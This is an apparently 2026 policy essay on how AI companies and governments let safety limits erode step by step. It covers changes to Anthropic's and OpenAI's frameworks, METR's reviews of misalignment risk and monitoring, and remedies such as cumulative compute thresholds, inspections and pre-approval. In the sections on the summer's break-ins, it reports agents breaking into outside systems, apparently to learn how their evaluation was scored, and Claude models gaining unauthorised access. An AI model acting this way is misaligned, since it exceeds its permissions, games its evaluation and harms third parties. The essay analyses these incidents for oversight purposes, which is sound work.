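In August, Anthropic still judged that it had not doubled the pace of progress, but with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's October estimate of the speed-up uses a slightly different baseline, but the threshold of 2 lies well inside its range, which shows how hard it is to tell whether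 models have crossed it.

The dispute had few practical consequences. Under the new policy, a company that crosses the line has to pursue goals it set for itself and can change. Successive risk reports are also hard to compare. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons had both changed since the previous report, so a risk rating of "low" in August did not mean quite what it would have meant in February.

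### The promise to pause

The original policy went beyond safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

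Version 3.0 dropped that language. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. It argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Any of the five companies in the earlier example could have made the same argument.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Its policy had always let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. In 2023 it could do this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely. They disliked the change at first but warmed to it because they prefer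 an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They concede, though, that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every such commitment as worthless.

On either view, the most important change is to the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors had none. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic no longer promises to protect against theft by the most capable states, and instead recommends that the whole industry do so. As a result, someone at the company now has to make a case for raising the safeguards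 rather than for lowering them.

Competition is the best explanation here, since Anthropic gave it as a reason. Measurement problems also contributed, because Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting governments and competitors to act. Feasibility was a problem too, since RAND had called the strictest of its security levels "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. As a result, no model visibly crossed the line that would have required a pause. Restructuring the policy early is harder to object to than a breach, because there is no single release to point to.

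The new policy isn't weaker in every respect. Anthropic now says less about when it would stop taking risks, but it has promised to tell the public more about the risks it is taking. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, ask for outside reviews.

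### Limits that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework changed in a similar direction. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) said it would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, each meant to trigger safeguards. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities, the most dangerous ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

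Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

These conditions prevent a developer from quietly lowering its safeguards. But safeguards can be better than a careless competitor's and still be inadequate, so the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard for everyone else. The condition about overall risk provides limited protection, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little risk and a third even less. Every company after the first can therefore meet the condition while the total risk stays high.

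Google DeepMind had already made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By that spring, all three companies had tied at least some of their limits to what the others did. Competition explains these clauses better than measurement or evidence does, although the companies have a reasonable point that a safeguard against weapons achieves little if the user can switch to a model without one.

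Laws now cover some of what developers' own safety frameworks cover, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second document to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep its older framework for practices that go beyond the law, which leaves it free to continue revising those practices.

### METR's October review

The dispute over thresholds would matter less if outsiders could confirm that the models were safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

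The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on some examples withheld from the public, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

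A safety case based on a model's weakness is temporary. Each improvement removes some of the reason for thinking the model safe, but no single improvement removes the last of it. A safety case based on good monitoring could survive a more capable model, or the company could at least strengthen the monitoring as the model improves.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the industry to act as a regulator, partly because it shares a building with some AI companies' staff. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has nevertheless publicly contradicted the company twice in two months, so it is hardly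 under Anthropic's control. Its weakness is that it has no power beyond reporting problems.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, so that selected organisations could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. On 9 June it followed with a public model, Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

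Anthropic's old policy had listed hacking as a capability under "active assessment", but the February rewrite removed the subject without explanation, as Williams and Freund noticed. Two months later, the company restricted the model because of its hacking capability, its most restrictive decision of the year. A developer can evidently respond to a dangerous step without having drawn a line in advance, but no threshold required Anthropic to act, and no rule specified when to lift the restriction.

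The restriction delayed distribution by about two months but doesn't seem to have slowed development. By August Anthropic had two more models that it had not released, and its staff were making heavy use of the stronger one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). They used it to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. The research threshold was meant to govern this internal use.

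### The summer's break-ins

METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a later New York Times report that executives had dismissed safety concerns people inside OpenAI raised months before the first such attack.

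Anthropic then found similar behaviour in its own records. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January and came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

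Anthropic's explanation of these incidents changed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. One is that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of the faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this claim. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company announced changes to its practices and planned an independent review.

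Neither company halted development in response. No framework had said in advance that a break-in would require a company to stop anything, so each decided afterwards what the incident meant and what to do about it. A break-in might seem a much clearer line than a test score, since breaking into someone else's computers is a crime when a person does it.

### Company leaders ask to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and that work on the risks needed time to catch up. He expected progress to "still seem fast". As a start, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*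 (Gibson, 2026) reported that the idea was gaining support.

The company leaders' public support for slowing down was potentially the most important response of the year, because an agreement would remove the excuse that competitors will carry on regardless. It quickly led to a lawsuit. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against coordination.

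Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected for a different reason. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, so it had an interest in the terms of any slowdown, and Karpf did not want the industry to police itself. Calvin's list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up Anthropic's own research, supports the same concern. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. He is right about the dates, but a company that meant to slow down would presumably have to revisit some of them.

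There is little sign that the pace fell. METR estimated that in October, a month after the essay, Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as before. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models. In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily in the meantime. Two months is a short time to judge by, since companies plan training runs and data centres well ahead.

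### Washington and Beijing

The American government responded to the summer's failures mainly through an agreement with the industry. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". On the same day OpenAI presented a range of products designed to make its AI more independent.

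California took a harder line and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A large penalty would give developers a reason to test more carefully before the next step. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and by then OpenAI had moved on to newer models.

In public, China has asked for cooperation, though one might expect it to object to improvements in American models if states were deterring each other as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two men did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

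Two days later Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and gave his reason for not working with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The leaders had much the same disagreement when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi again asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

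Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to have publicly threatened the other's AI projects because a particular model was too capable. The closest response is America's restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It targets China's progress in general rather than any one step. The lack of public threats is only weak evidence that the two governments have little fear of each other's AI, because covert sabotage would not appear in the public record. It is better evidence that neither has told the other where its red line is.

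A small change in terminology may make a red line harder to state. Trump has ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and the White House said Xi had agreed to the term. Researchers and treaty drafters had used the word for systems far beyond human ability, which some of them want to prohibit. If officials apply it to ordinary chatbots, a promise never to build superintelligence would have no definite meaning.

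### Adjustment instead of a halt

On a more favourable reading of this record, the right test is whether developers and governments fix problems, not whether they halt development. Most technologies become safer because people find and fix faults, usually without stopping the whole industry. Anthropic added filters when it could no longer rule out a biological threat. It held back Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 only with safeguards. After the break-ins, the companies changed their security and California went to court. METR reported in October that it and Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found that the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

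Amodei makes a similar case in his reply to Calvin. He lists sacrifices Anthropic made for safety, including the delay to Mythos, strict biological filters and support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced the company into several of them.

This reading has considerable merit. The faults were real, the responses went beyond public relations, and some responses came before any serious harm. A halt also has drawbacks, and METR assessed the risk from the July models as low, so stopping might have been an overreaction.

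But most of the adjustments followed an incident or an outside test. The gap in the biological filters went unnoticed for eleven months, and the January break-in for about seven. Neither is known to have done much harm. Finding faults months late is good enough while the harm is recoverable, which again depends on the models being too weak to do worse.

If adjustment is working, the response should also grow with the danger. Anthropic's response to hacking did, since the company put the most restrictions on the model that alarmed it most. But as its models came closer to the threshold for automated research, Anthropic reduced what it would have to do if they crossed it.

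## What could stop an advance made in small steps?

AI companies mostly kept their own limits where doing so required little sacrifice. Rivals and regulators can stop a gradual advance in other ways. They can make it easier for themselves to respond, make each step harder to take, or judge the steps together. They can also require permission before each step, so that the advance stops if they do nothing.

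### Changing what a step is worth

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass turns the five circumstances that favour the tactic into remedies: easier retaliation, steps that stay reversible, first steps that are harder to take, attention to repetition, and clear signals.

In the example with ten steps, the rival would lose 10 by retaliating to prevent a loss of 3, so retaliation wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to work. If it still worked only half the time but the rival lost less than 1.5 by using it, it would be worth using against a single step.

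Schelling describes an easy response of this kind in *The Art of Commitment*. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the threat worked. Truman could make this threat because the French depended entirely on those supplies. A country that buys its AI chips from a rival is in a similar position, so it has a strong reason to make its own.

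A state can also respond in a different area from the one where the step was taken. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, calls this "broadening the quarrel" and gives the speculative example of the United States cutting student visas for Chinese citizens in response to Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Such responses are easier to believe than a threat of war, but they rarely undo the step. Russia kept Crimea even though its prime minister estimated that Western sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015.

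Defenders do better to stop a step before it becomes permanent. Maass recommends fortifying likely targets and watching them closely, so that the defender can act before the aggressor digs in. Colas reports that most land grabs since 1990 have been in places without a garrison, and that a vigorous response during a land grab often makes it fail. But states may leave places without a garrison because they don't value them much, so troops may not be the only reason aggressors avoid garrisoned places.

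Whether a step in AI can be reversed depends largely on how a company releases a model. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it. Once the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy. A regulator could require a period of hosted use before publication, though this would delay researchers and small businesses that need their own copy. The regulator would also have to monitor how much hospitals and businesses depend on the hosted model. The waiting period would not help if the dangerous step happened inside the laboratory.

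Making an aggressor lose more at the start of each step discourages an advance in small steps, even if nobody retaliates. Suppose an aggressor wants 30 units of influence and loses 2 units at the start of every step, whatever its size. It loses 2 units if it takes everything at once, 20 if it takes ten steps, and 60 if it takes 30 steps, which is twice what it would gain.

For AI, the fixed cost might be a compulsory outside test before each release. The regulator would only have to notice that a release was coming, not judge how dangerous it was. But developers would have a reason to make fewer, larger releases, and they would then learn less than they do by releasing in stages. A test that a large company could easily afford might also keep a small company's harmless model off the market.

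In the ten-step example, attention to repetition has the largest effect, because a rival that connects the steps resists the first one. Maass advises governments to work out in advance when a series of small losses would begin to threaten something vital, and to maintain domestic support for resisting those losses. But a government watching for such patterns may mistake unplanned changes for a deliberate campaign.

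Clear signals are the weakest of the five remedies on their own. Maass points out that international law already prohibited conquest when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and when Russia seized Crimea. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, calls a clear declared policy "no panacea". He counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, the seizure of the Falklands, led to war, and no outside state fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. An aggressor who knows this record may reasonably doubt a promise to defend a small island.

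All five remedies take effort, and salami tactics target things the defender doesn't care about enough to make that effort. Maass doesn't solve this dilemma. It may be less severe for AI, because a government that hires people to test models can have them test every later release too. The cost of such a team might seem excessive for one slightly better chatbot but reasonable for a series of 50.

### Tripwires and unpredictable responses

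A tripwire force is a group of soldiers too small to stop an attack, whose deaths would make it very hard for their government to stay out of the war. Schelling's main example was the Western garrison in Berlin, about 12,000 troops surrounded by Soviet forces.

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that tripwire forces deter attacks. Governments don't always retaliate when their troops are killed. In the autumn of 1941, German submarine attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. An aggressor may also expect to win before help arrives, which would leave the defender facing a much harder war.

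Their best evidence is from Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By that September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion the following April, once Kim had persuaded him that it would be over in days. The United States did fight, so the small force failed to deter an attack even though the threat behind it was real.

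Berlin is weaker evidence for tripwires than it once seemed. According to Reiter and Poast, documents from Soviet and East German archives show no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison may have had no invasion to deter.

Other researchers are more favourable to tripwires. Altman thinks they are often the best tool against faits accomplis, although putting one in place can provoke a rival. A Chicago dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), argues that even a small force can make it hard for a government to back down, because of nationalism at home. In *Being There* (2017), Gartzke and Kagotani found that deterrence failed less often when more American forces were on an ally's territory, and more often when more were merely nearby. This supports stationing troops on an ally's territory but doesn't show how few are enough.

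The two sides may be describing different kinds of attack. Korea in 1950 was a full invasion by a state prepared for war. A state using salami tactics wants to avoid war, so even a few soldiers can spoil its plan by making it impossible to take the place without killing somebody. Tripwires should therefore work better against small advances than against invasions, which fits Colas's finding about garrisons.

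The nearest equivalent for AI would be foreign inspectors living at a data centre. They couldn't stop a training run, but a government that wanted to hide one would have to deceive or expel them, and an expulsion is much easier to see than a small improvement in a model. Someone would still have to respond. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and three years passed before anyone openly attacked its nuclear sites. A government might also expel inspectors over an unrelated quarrel, so an automatic attack would be reckless.

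Schelling also thought a state could benefit from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable". Suppose each step gains the aggressor 3, and the rival responds to one step in ten, chosen at random, in a way that makes the aggressor lose 40. The aggressor then expects to lose 4 per step to these responses, more than the 3 it gains, so it has no reason to begin. But the rival may not want to respond when the moment comes, if it would still lose 10 by responding and prevent a loss of only 1.5. Schelling doubted that a responsible government could look impetuous for ever. A state that attacked data centres at random would also mostly hit harmless ones.

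Unannounced inspections would also rely on a small chance of a large penalty, but without the recklessness. A regulator could examine one release in ten thoroughly and impose a heavy fine for hidden test results or missing safeguards. The threat would be believable because courts routinely fine companies, and an honest developer would lose only some staff time.

### Adding the steps together

Suppose a rule applies whenever an update uses more than a third as much computing power as the model's original training. A developer makes ten updates, each using 10 per cent of the original amount. No single update triggers the rule, but together they double the computing power used on the model. If the rule added the updates together, it would apply at the fourth. If it compared each update with all the computing power used before it, the tenth would count as only about 5 per cent.

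Small gains in capability scores can also add up without setting off a trigger. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, and no release in between added more than 3.2 points. A trigger that required a five-point rise over the previous record would never have been set off in that period, but it would have been set off in February if the rise had been measured from the October score.

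European law adds up the computing power used in successive updates to a model in some cases, though apparently not in all. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything a developer does to its own model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model. The developer must keep track of the total computing power for as long as the model exists. If training began with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and each update added a tenth of that, the seventh update would push the total past the threshold. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or earlier if it could foresee reaching it.

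A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if "the modification" uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines give no rule for adding up a series of modifications. The Commission might still treat ten modifications as one, because it calls the one-third trigger only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. But a company that relied on the number alone could keep modifying the model in small steps.

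The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is high so that most fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) is exempt from these duties. This sensibly protects the many companies that adapt a model for customer service or translation. Adding up successive changes would keep most of this protection, since a company that made one small change would still be exempt.

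Even a cumulative count can be too low. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation, without counting the computing power used to train the larger model. It can also leave out experiments that only taught its researchers something. Estimates may be wrong by 30 per cent, so a modification reported as using 31 per cent of the computing power that trained the original model could have used 40 per cent.

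The leading developers' models passed the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations some time ago, and a threshold that a model has already crossed can't be used to judge its next update. The European Commission's code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to comply with the EU's AI Act, covers these later updates. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must report to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must revise the report before releasing a change that materially alters what the model can do, including a change made through new tools or more computing power for each answer. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

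The six-month rule is useful against small steps because it doesn't depend on the size of any one step. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the best score on the Epoch index rose at a rate of about nine points every six months, which is much easier to see than the two or so points that a typical new record adds.

Under the code, a developer can skip some of the work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, and it may disregard minor increases in capability. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on sale before the code came out. This limits salami tactics, because a developer can't easily justify each new model by comparing it only with the one before. The remaining weakness is that each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk, and companies have often rewritten such levels.

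California's *SB 53*, which requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework, is similarly mixed. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so computing power added in small steps still counts. But a developer must publish a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" one. The law doesn't define that phrase, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they apply it. If a developer compared each version only with the last, a series of slightly modified versions could go unreported.

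The law's triggers have other gaps. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents. A cumulative count of computing power would not have helped there, because the problem was the agents' actions.

A fixed baseline also becomes outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter had written the rules for five to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The Commission can raise that threshold. It also interprets the "high-impact capabilities" that define systemic risk as those of the most advanced models at the time, so that standard rises as models improve. This is a reasonable way to decide which companies to watch, but a regulator deciding how much danger to accept needs a standard that stays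 fixed.

### Products built to fit under a limit

A limit that depends on one or two measurements can be avoided by changing just one of them, as happened with American export controls on chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but calculated just as fast. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model on which it built R1.

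The department revised the rule in October 2023. It replaced the limit on link speed with a limit on total computing performance. It also limited performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers getting round the rule by combining many smaller chips. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370 on the department's performance scale, just below the threshold of 2,400. The H20's fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but by that summer it had agreed to let sales resume.

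Nvidia was open about these chips and sold what the law allowed. The case still shows how a limit can lead a company to design products that fit just under it. The government took a year to respond to the A800 and about 18 months for the next round, and the chips sold in the meantime stayed in China.

Yet the 2023 revision did reduce the speed of the chips on offer. The A800 and H800 kept almost all the calculating speed of the originals, whereas the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's. A limit on the property that matters can make a seller give up a lot of performance, even if the seller designs its product to fall just under the limit. The rule also restricted some harmless products, such as the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games.

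A developer could likewise aim just below a limit on training compute, by stopping early or by using methods that the count leaves out. Regulators can reduce this problem by using several measures and keeping the power to act on models below the limit. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. This power makes the rule harder to evade but less predictable for honest companies.

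### Acting earlier, on chips and data centres

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis proposes moving the red line back to the production of advanced chips or to the concentration of computing power in large data centres. The aim is to prevent very advanced AI altogether rather than catch it in the last stages of development.

Chip factories take years to build, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. A government can see both, but it can't easily see a laboratory hand another tenth of its research to AI. Drawing a line early would also leave more time to respond. It could slow the problem in Gan's model of an agreed pause, in which cheating gets quicker as the supply of computing power grows.

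But the line is far from the danger, and most of what it would block is harmless. The same chips run weather forecasts, medical research and ordinary office software. Abecassis accepts that his proposal would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Every country that makes the chips or the machines for producing them would have to take part, including some that would lose a great deal of business.

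A fixed cap on computing power would also weaken over time. If better methods each year doubled what developers could do with a given amount of computing power, the same data centre could do eight times as much after three years. The cap would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and each reduction would affect machines that companies had already paid for.

An early line is easier to monitor but harder to enforce with threats. Few governments would risk a war over a factory that might contribute to a dangerous system years later. Abecassis asks why states don't already go beyond export controls to stop one another's progress in AI. One likely answer is that they don't yet think the danger is close enough. His line therefore suits an agreement, in which each side gives something up, better than a regime like MAIM.

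### Making developers show safety first

Salami tactics work by taking each small step first and leaving the other side to respond. A regulator that wants to stop a released model has to gather evidence, go to court and disrupt the people who use it. If the developer needs approval before each step, the regulator can stop a step by withholding approval. In Maass's model, the burden of responding then falls almost to nothing and the chance of success rises close to one, so even a very small step is worth refusing if it looks dangerous.

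Drug companies already have to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and regulators don't have to prove that it is harmful. Engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters had the opposite burden before the last Challenger launch, when NASA expected them to prove that the cold made the flight unsafe.

The European code includes a mild version of this duty. A developer has to justify the risks in detail before release and state the conditions that would invalidate its justification. But the developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

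American states have asked for less. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists some of what California's SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. No California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). After the summer's break-ins, the governor asked state agencies to consider mandatory outside verification and kill switches, with recommendations due on 16 November.

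A regulator would have to decide how much proof to demand that a step is safe. To be 95 per cent confident from trials alone that a step had less than a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it would need about 1,500 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run 1,500 realistic trials of an AI system escaping control, so the proof would have to combine tests with arguments about why the system couldn't cause a disaster or wouldn't try. Experts can disagree about such arguments. To add more than paperwork, the regulator would have to reject some plausible arguments without demanding certainty, which would lead it to approve nothing.

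The duty must also apply to the total risk. If the regulator approves every step with a risk below 0.2 per cent, 100 approvals can still add up to a risk of 18 per cent. The regulator could instead set a risk budget for the whole series, such as 1 per cent. Five steps at 0.2 per cent would use it up, and the developer would have to make its systems safer before going further. Nobody can measure these risks precisely, but a budget would at least require the developer to justify its estimate of the total.

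Approval would have to cover large training runs and the use of new models inside the company, because an intelligence recursion could begin before any release. Such approval would require inspectors with continuing access and would be slow. A new model now sets a record every seven or eight weeks, so even a two-month review would delay each leading model for longer than it stays in the lead.

However, mistakes would be far less dangerous than under MAIM. Refusing a harmless model delays a product, and the developer can appeal, whereas bombing a harmless data centre may start a war. Approval can therefore tolerate many more false alarms than sabotage can. The main weakness of approval is that a regulator has authority only in its own country, so developers will object that foreign competitors don't have to wait.

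### Remedies for tactics and for drift

Threats work better against a deliberate tactic, and rules work better against drift. Half of the remedies fit one problem better than the other, and the rest can help with both:

| Remedy | Who must act | What they must be able to see | Cost of a mistake | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper retaliation | Rival governments | Each step and who took it | A quarrel over a harmless project | Tactics |
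| Reversible steps | Developers and regulators | How far people depend on a model | Slower access to useful models | Both |
| A fixed cost per step | Regulators | Each release or training run | Fewer small, harmless releases | Both |
| Resident inspectors | Governments, by agreement | Expulsion or interference | A crisis over an unrelated dispute | Tactics |
| Random inspections | Regulators | A sample of steps | Some wasted staff time | Both |
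| A fixed baseline | Developers and regulators | The same measure over time | Reviews of harmless changes | Drift |
| Limits on chips and data centres | Countries that make or use the chips | Factories, sales and electricity use | Delays to unrelated work | Both |
| Safety shown first | Developers, then regulators | Evidence that the next step is safe | Delays to safe models | Drift |

A fixed baseline would help a company that only needs reminding how far its models have come. It can fail when a company deliberately takes small steps to avoid scrutiny, because that company would look for whatever the baseline doesn't measure. A rule requiring one would therefore also need inspections and penalties.

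A threat can also make drift harder to correct, because it gives a company's staff a reason to decide that a model hasn't crossed a line. Anthropic gave a similar reason for reducing the consequences of its thresholds. An outside reviewer would reduce this temptation. So would a modest first response, such as a short pause for testing, which a company could accept without losing its business.

Governments often won't know whether a developer is taking small steps as a deliberate tactic or drifting. A cumulative baseline helps because it shows how far the developer has gone, whatever the reason.
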